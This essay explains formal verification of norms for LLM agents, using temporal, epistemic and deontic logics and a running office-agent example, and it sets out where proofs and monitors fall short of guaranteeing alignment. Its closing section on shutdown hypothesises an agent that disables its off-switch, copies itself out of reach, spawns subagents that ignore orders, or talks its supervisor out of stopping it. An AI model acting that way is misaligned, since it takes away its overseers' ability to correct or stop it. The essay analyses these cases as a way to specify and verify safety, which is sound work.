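# What formal verification of agent norms can and cannot guarantee about alignment

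## Norms, agents and what a proof establishes

Formal verification is the use of proof to show that a mathematical description of a system has a stated property. Designers of processors and communication protocols use it where testing is not reliable enough. Since the early 2000s, researchers on multi-agent systems have also applied it to rules about what a program must do, what it may do, and what it must know before acting. More recently, researchers have applied it to agents built on large language models (LLMs). *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on how to specify, verify or enforce safe behaviour in such agents.

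An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions to finish a task. In an LLM agent, the language model picks a tool to call, such as a search or a file deletion, receives the result and picks again. Several agents acting in one environment make up a multi-agent system. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. Alignment is broader and harder to define. An AI system is aligned when it acts as the people it serves or affects intend, including in situations nobody tested. An agent could follow all its written norms and still be misaligned, because people rarely write down everything they intend.

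An office agent that manages a company's shared files might be subject to two norms. It may delete a file only after the file's owner approves, and if it deletes a file without approval, it must report the deletion. A new employee would understand both norms immediately, but to prove that the agent follows them, someone has to represent the agent as one mathematical object and the norms as another.

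### States, time and knowledge

Formal verification represents the agent as a mathematical model, which consists of states and transitions. (The neural network inside an LLM agent is also called a "model"; here it is called the "learned model".) Dantas and colleagues give a standard form, the Kripke structure M = (S, S₀, R, L). S is a finite set of states, S₀ contains the states in which the system may start, R specifies which states can follow each state, and L labels each state with the basic facts true in it. For an LLM agent, a state might record the progress of the task and the tools already called, and the transitions are the agent's actions.

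Six states are enough to model the office agent and a single file: waiting, approval, deletion after approval, deletion without approval, report and finished. From waiting, the system can stay there, move to approval, or move directly to deletion without approval. Approval leads to deletion after approval and then to finished. Deletion without approval leads to report and then to finished. Once finished, the system stays there. The labels *approve*, *delete* and *report* mark the relevant states. A run is any path that starts at waiting and follows the transitions.

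Both norms concern order in time, and for that logicians use temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into program verification in 1977. It adds to "and", "not" and "if … then" a few operators that look forwards or backwards along a run. Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026), in *Tempus fugit*, a paper on a browser game that teaches the logic to beginners, define the main ones over a finite sequence of steps:

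| Operator | Common letter | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| next p | X | there is a step i + 1, and p is true there |
| always p | G | p is true at step i and at every later step |
| eventually p | F | p is true at step i or at some later step |
| once p | P | p is true at step i or at some earlier step |

The letters F and P are a trap for newcomers, since deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, uses the same two for "forbidden" and "permitted". With words in place of letters, the approval rule becomes

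always (delete → once approve)

and the reporting rule becomes

always ((delete ∧ ¬ once approve) → eventually report),

where → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Suppose a log has four steps: nothing happens, the agent deletes the file, the owner approves, the agent reports. At the deletion step "once approve" is false, because the approval still lies in the future, so the log breaks the approval rule. It satisfies the reporting rule.

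Whether a log satisfies a norm can depend on small conventions. "Once" includes the present step in both Bisping and colleagues' work and *Reelay* (2026), a monitoring tool, so an approval that arrives in the same step as the deletion counts. If the log ends before any report, "eventually report" is false on the finite reading, whereas Pnueli's logic originally dealt with infinite runs, in which a report could always still come. Dantas and colleagues adopt the finite reading because an agent's plan is a finite list of actions.

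Some norms also depend on what an agent knows. In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, K_a p means "agent a knows that p" and is true when p holds in every state that a cannot tell apart from the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. There is no dog in the yard, but the dog never barks, so the yard would sound the same to her with it there. She therefore knows that the hen is there but not whether the dog is. Under this definition, whatever an agent knows is true, because the actual state is always among those it cannot rule out.

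Suppose the file's owner sometimes approves by telephone, through a colleague, while the office agent sees only its inbox. When the inbox is empty, the agent cannot distinguish a state in which the owner has approved by telephone from one in which she has not. If it deletes the file after a call it never heard about, it satisfies the approval rule by luck. A stricter norm, always (delete → K_a once approve), prevents this by requiring the agent to know that the owner has approved whenever it deletes the file.

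*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, by Halpern and Moses, defines knowledge in this sense for processors exchanging messages. Roughly, a processor knows whatever follows from its view of the system, whether or not it ever draws the conclusion, so saying that an agent knows something does not describe what goes on inside it. What the agent knows also depends on which runs the modeller included. In a model without forged approval emails, the office agent "knows" that the owner approved as soon as an email arrives, but it no longer knows this once forged emails are added to the model, even though the agent and its inbox are the same.

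Time and knowledge combine in one formula. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, writes the requirement that an observer a should find out about every error e as

always (e → eventually K_a once e).

If e is a deletion without approval and a is the owner, this is presumably the point of the reporting rule, but it is not equivalent to the rule. An agent that reports every unapproved deletion, but sometimes also sends a report when it has deleted nothing, follows the rule. Yet an owner who sees only the reports never knows that a deletion took place. Bollig gives an example of the same kind, in which the observer can never distinguish runs with an error from runs without one.

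### Three kinds of verification, and testing

A model checker automatically searches a model's states to test whether every run satisfies a formula. It returns "yes" if every run does, and otherwise returns a run that breaks the formula. On the six-state model, it would reject the approval rule and return the path from waiting to deletion without approval. It would accept the reporting rule, because the only way out of an unapproved deletion leads through a report. Besides general-purpose checkers, there are specialised ones such as MCMAS, which is made for groups of agents and can handle knowledge operators.

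In theorem proving, a person describes the system as a mathematical theory, states a property of it, and puts considerable effort into building a proof, which a program such as Isabelle or Coq checks line by line. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, lists general applicability and hard guarantees among the method's advantages, along with the high involvement of the user. For the office agent, the proof would use induction, showing that no file is missing without approval at the start and that no permitted action can change that. This argument covers any number of files and owners, whereas a model checker that works through explicit states needs the number fixed. If no proof is found, however, the user often cannot tell whether the statement is false or just hard to prove, and gets no example of a run that violates it.

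A runtime monitor checks a formula against the events of a single run as they happen. Bollig gives it three possible verdicts: true, false, and "?" for a run that could still satisfy or violate the formula. For the approval rule, the monitor returns "?" until an approval or a deletion occurs. If the deletion comes first, it returns false. If the approval comes first, it returns true permanently, because the formula requires only one approval. For the reporting rule, it can never return false while the run continues, because the report could always be the next event. To get an alarm, an engineer has to add a deadline, such as requiring a report within ten steps.

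*COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a working-group report on runtime verification, makes the usual comparison between model checking, which considers all possible executions, and monitoring, which considers one. Monitoring covers less, but it observes the real system, so its verdict does not depend on whether someone modelled the states and transitions correctly.

Testing also uses the real system, but runs it only in a finite number of chosen situations. It estimates the agent's behaviour from those situations, which is how *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) contrasts it with formal methods. A monitor instead takes whatever run occurs and decides formally whether that run satisfies the formula. Tests can miss rare violations. Suppose the office agent deletes without approval in one request out of a thousand, independently each time. The chance that 500 test requests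 reveal no violation is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. A proof over all runs leaves no chance of missing a violation, provided that the runs in the model are the runs of the agent.

### From the model to the deployed agent

Model checking and theorem proving establish only statements of the form M ⊨ φ, read "model M satisfies formula φ". Such a statement refers to neither the office agent itself nor the norms as the owner understands them. An engineer could make the approval rule true of the six-state model by erasing the transition from waiting to deletion without approval, but this would not change the running agent's ability to delete files.

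Several steps separate a tool's output from a claim about the deployed agent. If the check is sound, a "yes" from the tool means that the model M satisfies the formula φ (M ⊨ φ). If M matches the agent, then the agent's own runs satisfy φ for as long as the agent stays as modelled. And if φ expresses what the owner meant, the agent keeps the norm. A guarantee therefore depends on four things, namely the soundness of the check, the match between model and system, the stability of the system, and the meaning of the formula. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for whatever must be right for a proof to apply but is not itself proved. Dantas and colleagues judge that, for LLM agents, every stage from writing the specification to enforcing it is fragile.

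A formal rule can differ from what its author meant without anyone noticing. Under the approval rule as written, one approval lasts forever. If the owner approves the deletion and then withdraws her approval, "once approve" remains true and the agent may still delete the file. If somebody restores the file a year later, the agent may delete it again. A checker would not flag either deletion, because the formula holds, so only someone who asks the owner what she wanted will notice the error.

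Most of the difficulty with LLM agents lies in matching the model to the system. Slides for RWTH Aachen's *Model Checking* course warn that any verification of this type is "only as good as the model of the system". For example, the office agent might overwrite a file with an empty one or move it to a folder that another program clears every night, and a model with a single delete action includes neither possibility. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, note that multi-agent systems are hard to model, and they use runtime monitors for the parts that a model checker cannot decide. The environment needs modelling too. *Temporal Runtime Verification using Monadic Difference Logic* (2007) points out that if the model of the environment is wrong, a checker may accept or reject a property based on runs that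 never occur in practice.

Bollig distinguishes white-box systems, where the model accurately reflects the implementation, from gray-box systems, where the model deliberately leaves things open, and black-box systems, for which no reliable model exists. An LLM agent is mostly a black box with ordinary software around it. One common response, which Dantas and colleagues describe, is to have the formal model treat every listed action as possible whenever the language model makes a choice. A proof of the approval rule then holds whichever listed action the language model picks. This causes false alarms, because the checker will also reject a rule over choices the agent would never make. The approach can also give false assurance about secrecy. Suppose a norm requires that a colleague never learn of a certain deletion. A proof of it relies on there being other runs, without the deletion, that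 look the same to her. If those runs exist only in the model, she can work out the secret in reality even though the proof is correct.

The soundness of the check is the most mathematical of the four parts, but it still needs attention because checkers and monitors are programs, which have bugs. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reports that most runtime-verification tools in use are themselves unverified, and presents a monitor that is verified. The monitor detects faults that arise when several LLM agents share data, for example when one agent reads a value twice and gets different answers because another agent changed it in between. A machine-checked proof shows that the detector is sound and complete, meaning that it flags a fault exactly when the recorded history contains one. The proof does not establish that the recording is faithful, which is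 again a question of match.

Stability is the easiest part to forget, because the proof stays the same when stability fails. The supplier may replace the learned model with a newer version. An administrator may give the office agent a tool for managing backups, or let department heads approve deletions on an owner's behalf. After any of these changes, M ⊨ φ is still true, but M describes the agent as it was before the change, and somebody has to notice the mismatch.

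## Writing a norm as a formula

The temporal formula always (delete → once approve) describes what happens on a run. It contains no symbol for "must", and a deletion without approval makes it false. Logicians and computer scientists have developed other notations that separate what an agent does from what it ought to do. Some add an operator for obligation, some divide an agent's states into correct and faulty ones, and some mark certain transitions as forbidden. These notations give different results even in simple cases, including the office agent's duty to report a deletion it should not have made.

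### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

Modern deontic logic began in 1951, when Georg Henrik von Wright observed that "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" relate to one another much as "necessary", "possible" and "impossible" do. Standard deontic logic (SDL) grew out of this idea. The survey chapter *Deontic Logic* calls the name a misnomer because specialists no longer regard the system as a standard, but SDL remains the usual starting point.

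In SDL, Op means "it ought to be that p". Forbidden and permitted follow by definition: Fp is O¬p, and Pp is ¬O¬p. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, an overview of the field, describe the semantics. Each world has a non-empty set of ideal alternatives, in which things go as that world's norms require. Op is true if p holds in all of these alternatives, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. Two axioms matter here:

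K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: Op → Pp

Axiom D is equivalent to ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), so it rules out conflicts of duty. It holds because there is always at least one ideal world, and p cannot be both true and false in it. SDL does not include Op → p, because agents do not always do what they ought to do.

Let d stand for "the agent deletes the file without approval" and r for "the agent reports a deletion". The approval rule becomes O¬d, and d ∧ O¬d describes a violation of it.

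The reporting rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once another obligation has been broken. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations are hard to write as formulas, using four sentences about a man who ought to help his neighbours. The office version needs one extra norm, which bans false reports that would leave the owner unsure whether a deletion took place.

| | In words | In SDL |
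|---|---|---|
| Deletion ban | The agent must not delete the file without approval | O¬d |
| False-report ban | It ought to be that if the agent does not do so, it does not report | O(¬d → ¬r) |
| Reporting duty | If the agent does so, it must report | d → Or |
| Fact | The agent has done so | d |

Nothing seems wrong with this list. An agent broke a rule and now has to own up. In SDL, however, the four formulas contradict one another:

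1. By axiom K, the false-report ban gives O¬d → O¬r.
2. Together with the deletion ban, this gives O¬r: the agent ought not to report.
3. The reporting duty and the fact give Or: the agent ought to report.
4. By axiom D, Or gives Pr, which is ¬O¬r and contradicts O¬r.

Under the two bans, the ideal set can include only worlds with no deletions and no reports, but the reporting duty requires a report in every ideal world. No world meets both conditions, yet the set must contain at least one world.

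This formalization also creates a problem for verification, because the three norms alone entail that the agent has not deleted the file. The two bans give O¬r, axiom D then gives ¬Or, and the contrapositive of the reporting duty gives ¬d. An engineer who added the norms as axioms to a theory of the office could therefore prove that no unapproved deletion ever happens, without knowing anything about the agent.

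One might suspect a clumsy translation, since "if" can go inside or outside the O. There are four combinations, which *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses as a classroom exercise in Isabelle, and none of them works:

| False-report ban | Reporting duty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬r) | d → Or | contradiction |
| ¬d → O¬r | d → Or | the false-report ban follows from the fact |
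| O(¬d → ¬r) | O(d → r) | the reporting duty follows from the deletion ban |
| ¬d → O¬r | O(d → r) | both conditional norms are redundant |

This redundancy means that the formula has lost the content of the norm. O(d → r) follows from O¬d, but so does O(d → q) for any q, such as "the agent also deletes the backups". With both conditionals inside the O, one can derive that the agent ought not to report, even after it has deleted the file. The same paper mentions a structure of this kind in an actual law, the European Union's data-protection regulation (GDPR).

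### Repairs to standard deontic logic

Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction but keeps both Or and O¬r. SDL's remaining rules then make everything both obligatory and forbidden (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*), so the agent would also be obliged to delete every other file on the server.

A more popular repair introduces a two-place operator, O(r/d), for "r ought to hold given d". Bengt Hansson and David Lewis interpreted it by ranking worlds, so that O(r/d) is true if r holds in the best of the worlds where d holds. In the office example, the best worlds contain neither deletion nor report, the next best contain both, and the rest rank below. All four sentences are then true. However, O(r/d) and d no longer imply Or, because the plain operator still refers to the best worlds overall, and those contain no report. The logic ranks the options after a violation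 but does not produce an unconditional duty to report. McNamara and Prakken note that the contradiction returns if one adds the inference from O(r/d) and d to Or while keeping the one that derives O¬r.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead distinguish two kinds of "ought". In their logic, the office sentences imply that ideally the agent ought neither to delete nor to report, and that actually it ought to report. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), which uses several logics to check the reasoning of language models, includes this one because an obligation does not vanish when it is violated. One objection, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that actual obligations depend on what the agent has decided. An agent that has resolved to delete the file, but could still change its mind, would already be free of the actual obligation not to delete it, which seems too easy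 a way out of a duty. The logic has also needed repairs. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) lists a 2017 paper by Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen on a conflict between some of the logic's semantic conditions, and a 2022 revision by Carmo and Jones. The trusted base for a proof in such a logic therefore includes the logic itself.

Adding time to the logic is perhaps the most natural fix for the office agent example. The agent ought not to delete the file, but once it has, it ought to report the deletion. These duties hold at different times, so they do not conflict. But suppose the contrary-to-duty rule is that if the agent deletes without approval, it must delete to the recycle bin. Both duties now concern the same action at the same time. Deleting to the recycle bin entails deleting, and in SDL anything that an obligatory act entails is also obligatory, so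 the agent ought to delete the file. This is James Forrester's 1984 puzzle of the gentle murderer (if you murder, murder gently), and McNamara and Prakken judge temporal solutions inadequate for it.

John-Jules Meyer's dynamic deontic logic attaches obligations to actions, and an action is forbidden if performing it leads to a violation state. The original version cannot record that an agent has deleted a file. Meyer's remedy is to add a predicate for completed actions, but one can then derive that the agent ought both not to delete the file and to report having deleted it. Several other repairs share this oddity.

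### Correct and faulty states

In the ideal-worlds semantics nobody has to say where the ideal worlds come from. That is awkward for an engineer, who has a program with states and needs to know which of them are ideal. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, answer by starting from the program. Each agent i has a set of local states, which hold all the information available to it, and a global state combines one local state per agent with a state of the environment. The modeller divides each agent's local states into allowed ("green") states, of which there must be at least one, and disallowed ("red") states. Writing lᵢ(g) for agent i's local state in the global state g, and Gᵢ for its green states, the truth condition is:

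M, g ⊨ Oᵢφ if and only if M, g′ ⊨ φ for every global state g′ with lᵢ(g′) ∈ Gᵢ.

In the six-state model, the natural choice is to colour "deletion without approval" red and the rest green. If u labels the red state, Oₐ¬u is true for the office agent a only because of the colouring, so checking it reveals nothing. The operator is more useful for checking what else holds while the agent functions correctly. Suppose the model also contains a program that clears a shared folder every night. Then Oₐ(missing → approved), meaning "whenever the agent is functioning correctly, any missing file was approved for deletion", is false, although the office agent has done nothing wrong.

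Lomuscio and Sergot warn that it "would not be appropriate" to read Oᵢφ as "it is obligatory for agent i that φ". Under the operator's truth condition, if the server's clock runs in every state of the model, Oₐ(the clock runs) is true, even though the agent has no duty to keep the clock running. Raimondi and Lomuscio (2005), in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking*, repeat the warning when they add Oᵢ to the checker MCMAS, alongside operators for time and knowledge. A result stated with this operator is about correct functioning as the modeller defines it.

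The approach can also express what one agent knows on the assumption that another is functioning correctly, which plain epistemic logic cannot. Suppose the owner's inbox contains no report. She cannot rule out an unapproved deletion, because the agent may have just made one, but she can if she considers only states in which the agent is green. Lomuscio and Sergot point out that such knowledge need not be true. If the agent has just deleted her file without approval, she still "knows", on the assumption that it works correctly, that it has not. A claim that the owner will always know about deletions may therefore depend on the behaviour it is supposed to cover.

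In SDL, "the owner ought to know that the agent deleted her file" implies that the agent ought to have deleted it, because knowledge implies truth. Lennart Åqvist raised this puzzle in 1967 with the example of a spouse's adultery. On Lomuscio and Sergot's reading, the inference is harmless because it means only that if the owner has the information in every correct state, the deletion occurs in every correct state. People usually mean something else by "ought to know", and Lomuscio and Sergot leave those other senses open.

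### Forbidden transitions

Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge apply norms to the transitions between states. They define a normative system as the set η of forbidden transitions, a subset of the set R of all possible transitions. Every state must have at least one permitted outgoing transition, much as axiom D requires at least one ideal world. One can see what the norms achieve by removing η from the model and checking a temporal formula on what remains.

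For the approval rule, η contains a single transition, from waiting to deletion without approval. Removing it makes the formula always (delete → once approve) true. This proves nothing about what the running agent can do, but removing the transition is legitimate here because the result is only that the agent deletes no file without approval if it complies.

*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) starts from the observation that in any real system some agents may not comply with the norm. One can model this by removing only the compliant agents' forbidden transitions and checking whether the goal still holds. For example, if a second agent can also delete files and ignores the rule, only the owner's files that it cannot reach are safe.

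Partial compliance matters for the reporting rule too. The model can also include a forbidden transition from deletion without approval straight to finished, with no report. Removing every forbidden transition leaves no run that reaches an unapproved deletion, so the reporting rule holds vacuously. Testing the rule requires keeping the forbidden deletion in the model and removing only the transition that skips the report.

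Forbidding transitions has an advantage over colouring states when an agent can reach the same state by both an acceptable route and an unacceptable one. If an agent must report before finishing, a norm can forbid the transition to "finished" without a report, whereas a colouring needs two copies of the "finished" state, one for each route. Marek Sergot and Robert Craven's coloured transition systems, on which *A unified logical framework* builds, mark both states and transitions as green or red.

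### Temporal formulas without a deontic operator

The simplest option is to leave the norm as a temporal formula, which ordinary model checkers and monitors accept as is. This also avoids Chisholm's contradiction, as long as the engineer checks each norm separately. An agent that deletes without approval and then reports fails one norm and passes the other, which seems right. If the engineer joins the norms into one formula with "and", the run fails at the deletion whether or not the agent then reports.

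Deadlines are easy to add but leave some decisions to the author. "Report within two steps" becomes

always (u → (report ∨ next (report ∨ next report))).

The formula counts the agent's steps, and a step of an LLM agent may take a second or an hour, so a deadline in working days needs a clock in the model. The formula also treats a late report the same as no report. If the owner would rather have the report late than never, someone has to add a contrary-to-duty norm that applies once the deadline has passed.

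### Blocking violations or punishing them

Whichever notation the engineer picks, they must still decide whether the agent should be able to break the norm. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues use the term regimentation when the system makes a violation impossible, as ticket gates do at a station. Enforcement leaves the violation possible and responds afterwards, like a fine from an inspector.

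Their programming language can either punish violations or prevent them. "Counts-as" rules turn physical facts into normative ones. For example, being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation, and a sanction rule imposes a fine of ten euros. Being on the train without a ticket counts as a special violation, written viol⊥, which can never occur. Before each action, the system computes the resulting state and blocks the action if viol⊥ would be true in that state. For the office agent, the approval rule could have the form {deleted, not approved} ⇒ {viol⊥}. If the rule used an ordinary violation marker instead, the agent could delete the file without approval, and a sanction rule might then suspend its access.

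Regimentation gives the stronger guarantee, but Dastani and colleagues object that it drastically reduces the agents' autonomy. In the office, it would also stop the agent from deleting a file that is spreading a virus while the owner is on holiday. Enforcement allows for such cases, but it works only if the system can observe violations, and an agent that empties a file instead of deleting it may go undetected. Regimentation also depends on recognising the action. Less obviously, it can block an action that nobody meant to forbid, because a contradiction produced by the counts-as rules entails viol⊥.

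### Two meanings of "may"

Suppose the office policy does not mention archiving. The agent may archive files if everything not forbidden is permitted, but not if it needs explicit permission. An engineer who writes only prohibitions has chosen the first interpretation, perhaps without noticing.

Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, compares two formal notions of permission. Let ok mean that all normative demands are met, □ "necessarily" and ◇ "possibly". Weak permission is ◇(ok ∧ φ), meaning φ can happen in a compliant way. This is SDL's P, the absence of a prohibition. Strong permission is □(φ → ok), meaning φ can happen only in compliant ways. If the agent may archive a file only after making a backup, archiving is weakly permitted but not strongly permitted.

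Weak and strong permission both lead to odd inferences. If an agent has weak permission to read a file, it follows that it has permission to read it or destroy it, which is Ross's paradox. Conversely, if reading the file is strongly permitted, then so is reading it and forwarding it to a competitor, because that is also a way of reading it. A list of allowed actions for a real agent therefore has to name actions narrowly enough that every way of performing them is acceptable.

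With several agents, permission becomes ambiguous in a further way. Shi imagines a factory that may discharge any amount of a pollutant "as long as the fish is not killed". More than 100 grams a day kills the fish, and a factory upstream may discharge up to 60. If permission covers every amount that *ensures* the fish's survival, the limit is 40 grams. If it covers every amount that *admits of* survival, the limit is 100, and whether the fish survives depends on how much the other factory discharges. Shi proves that, in general, none of the four resulting permissions (weak or strong, to ensure or to admit) can be defined from the others. For an office agent that shares a server with a clean-up program, "may tidy up as long as a copy of each file survives" needs the "ensures" reading. Otherwise each program may delete one copy because the other might keep the second, and both copies could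 be lost.

### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

An agent can act only on the information it has, so many practical norms refer to that information. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, write Bₐc for "agent a believes c" and B̂ₐc for "a cannot rule out c". They give the example of a self-driving car that should move right for an ambulance when there may be a cyclist there. **F**(right | Bₐ cyclist) forbids the move only if the car believes that a cyclist is present, while **F**(right | B̂ₐ cyclist) forbids it whenever the car cannot rule one out. Similarly, if an office agent has an empty inbox and no idea whether a file's owner approved deleting it, a norm of the first kind does not forbid the deletion, but a norm of the second kind does. Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false, so an agent deceived by a forged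 approval email can delete the file without approval and still satisfy the second norm.

The logic also treats contrary-to-duty norms in a new way. The designer lists conditional norms explicitly, and each takes effect only when its condition is true. After an unapproved deletion, the reporting duty is in effect and the false-report ban is not, so Chisholm's contradiction disappears. Each norm has a weight, and when norms conflict, the agent picks the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. If the deletion ban weighs 10 and the reporting duty 3, deleting and reporting has a total of 10 and deleting without reporting has a total of 13, so the first correctly ranks as the better decision.

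But when norms have weights, one norm can be outweighed by others. If we add a duty to free disk space by Friday with weight 12, the best decision for an agent without approval is to delete the file and report it. Whoever sets the weights has to foresee such combinations.

When uncertain, the agent assumes the worst case among the situations it considers possible. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that its choice matches the objectively best one if the norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are accurate. Accuracy is a strong assumption for an agent that reads emails from strangers, because the emails may give it false beliefs.

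Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, derives obligations from expected value instead. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. If value is the number of survivors and both shafts are equally likely, blocking either shaft has an expected value of 5 and blocking neither has 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. If the ideal worlds are those in which all ten survive, SDL implies that the rescuers ought to block a shaft, because a shaft is blocked in every such world. Cignarale's logic gives the plausible answer, but it requires someone to assign a numerical value to every possible world. In its present form, it also treats all worlds the agent considers possible as equally likely.

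### What each encoding leaves out

Standard deontic logic (SDL) has no notation for agents or times. If r means that the deletion is reported, the formula O(r) makes reporting obligatory but does not specify who must report or by when, so a colleague who mentions the deletion a year later fulfils the obligation.

Green and red states let the modeller express who is at fault, but not that a duty begins. The set of green states doesn't depend on the current state, so Oᵢφ is true in every state of a model or in none, and no obligation can come into force when the agent deletes the file. Two colours also cannot rank violations. The state after a late confession must be either green, which classes the agent as fully correct again, or red, which classes it the same as if it had stayed silent.

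A set of forbidden transitions cannot express "eventually report". If the agent may stay silent for one more step, it may do so at every step, and no single transition violates the norm. The modeller has to set a deadline, add a step counter to the states, and forbid the transition that exceeds the deadline.

Temporal formulas express deadlines and order well, but they have no built-in way to express permission. A run in which the agent archives a file shows that it did so, but not whether it was allowed to. A formula for "the agent did this and ought not to have" also requires an added violation marker.

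The logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni restricts obligations to single facts, which keeps the reasoning simple and blocks Ross's paradox. As a result, it cannot express "the agent must restore the file or notify the owner", because that obligation contains an "or". It also cannot express an obligation to hold a belief, such as being sure of the owner's identity before acting.

All these notations take *approve* and *report* as given labels. Someone still has to write a rule for whether an email reading "fine, whatever" counts as approval, and Dastani and colleagues at least provide counts-as rules for including it in the program.

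## Which alignment properties can be stated formally

People may want an office agent to follow rules about deleting files, keep secrets, admit mistakes, leave them able to switch it off, behave the same when nobody is watching, tell the truth and have good values. Some of these properties are harder to formalize because the formula has to refer to more. A limit on actions concerns one run at a time, but secrecy also depends on other runs that would look the same to an observer, and honesty seems to depend on what goes on inside the agent.

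### Limits on actions

Temporal logic is enough for rules about actions and approvals. It can also repair the rule always (delete → once approve), under which one approval lasts forever. The repair needs two more operators that look backwards. "Previous p" is true if p held one step earlier, and "p since q" is true if q held at some step up to now and p has held at every step after that one. The rule becomes

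always (delete → previous ((¬withdraw ∧ ¬delete) since approve)).

Each deletion now needs an earlier approval that the owner has not withdrawn and the agent has not already used. A model checker can decide whether a finite model meets this condition. Because the condition concerns only the past, a monitor can also check it at each deletion and block those that fail. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes a broad class of such properties, which software around an AI can enforce whatever the AI tries. The paper excludes truthfulness and non-deception from this class.

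### Secrets and the duty to inform

Suppose the agent schedules meetings and must not find out that a certain employee is ill. If "secret" stands for her illness and a for the agent, the norm is

AG ¬K_a secret,

where A means "on every run from here on" and G means "always". The formula covers what the agent could infer as well as what people tell it. If only ill employees have a weekly gap in their calendars, and the agent can see the calendars, the formula is false.

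However, knowledge in this sense requires certainty. If the model includes even one run in which a healthy employee has such a gap, the agent does not know that an employee with the gap is ill. The formula is then true, even though the gap still makes illness very likely. The formula also allows the agent to learn that an employee is healthy, and ruling that out requires AG ¬K_a ¬secret as well.

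For the duty to keep a human supervisor h informed, the formula is

AG (incident → AF K_h incident),

where F means "eventually". The label *incident* needs some care. If it marks only the step at which a deletion happens, K_h incident is false by the time a report arrives, because whatever a person knows is true and the deletion is over. The label has to mean "an incident has occurred" and remain true afterwards. The formula also credits the supervisor with everything that follows from her inbox, including emails she has not opened.

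Checkers such as MCMAS can decide both formulas on a finite model, but errors in the model affect them differently. Adding runs that never happen can only make the duty to inform harder to satisfy, so an engineer who is unsure whether a run is possible can include it and risk only a false alarm. For secrecy, adding a run that never happens or leaving out a real one can hide a leak.

### The ability to stop the agent

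*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set for a "corrigible" agent in 2015. The agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down. A temporal formula such as always (press → eventually off) captures part of the first requirement. But an agent that removes the button also satisfies this formula, because nobody can then press it.

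Preserving an ability calls for a logic of what people can bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, which means that the group A has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. In the underlying model, every agent picks one of its available actions at each state, and the combination determines the next state. The requirement that a human h can always stop the agent is

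AG ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off.

If "off" includes the agent's copies, the formula is false whenever the agent can copy itself to a server that h cannot reach, even if it never does. *Human Control* (2023) models the agent's decision to obey separately from whether it and any subagents have shut down, since an agent might obey after creating subagents that do not. In the off-switch game of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the assistant can disable the switch and act, wait for the human, or shut itself off. The human gets a move only if the assistant waits, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off fails as soon as the assistant disables the switch.

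The formula does not cover everything on Soares's list. An agent that talks its supervisor out of pressing the shutdown button leaves her able to press it, so manipulation needs a separate norm. The formula also requires only that she can eventually shut the agent down, which may be too late. Requiring that she can do so within two steps gives ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X (off ∨ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off), where X means "next".

ATL can also express what an agent is permitted to bring about. Shi translates "a has a permitted action that ensures φ" as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(d_a ∧ φ), where d_a means that a's last action was permitted.

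An extension of ATL helps with the stability problem that arises if someone gives the agent a new tool after the proof. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) adds operators for granting and revoking actions. For example, [⊤ : copy → {a}]⁺ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off means that the human could still stop agent a if a acquired the action of copying itself. The modeller has to specify in advance what copying would do. Checking such formulas takes time polynomial in the size of the model, as for ordinary ATL.

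These efficient checks assume that everyone sees the full state. Suppose the agent runs on one of two servers, and the supervisor can cut the power to only one before the agent locks her out. She can stop the agent if she sees which server it is using. But a strategy under partial information must prescribe the same action in situations that look the same, so if she can't tell which server it is using, no strategy guarantees that she stops it.

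When agents have partial information and remember everything they have seen, checking ATL is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, published the first formal proof. For any Turing machine, they construct a three-agent game in which agents 1 and 2 can keep a condition true forever if and only if the machine never halts. The game's possible histories form a tree, and every other level encodes the machine's tape, with roughly one branch per cell. Agents 1 and 2 each cannot tell certain neighbouring branches apart, so an action forced on an agent in one branch must also occur in the next, which carries the computation from cell to cell. An algorithm for checking ATL under these conditions would therefore solve the halting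 problem, which is impossible.

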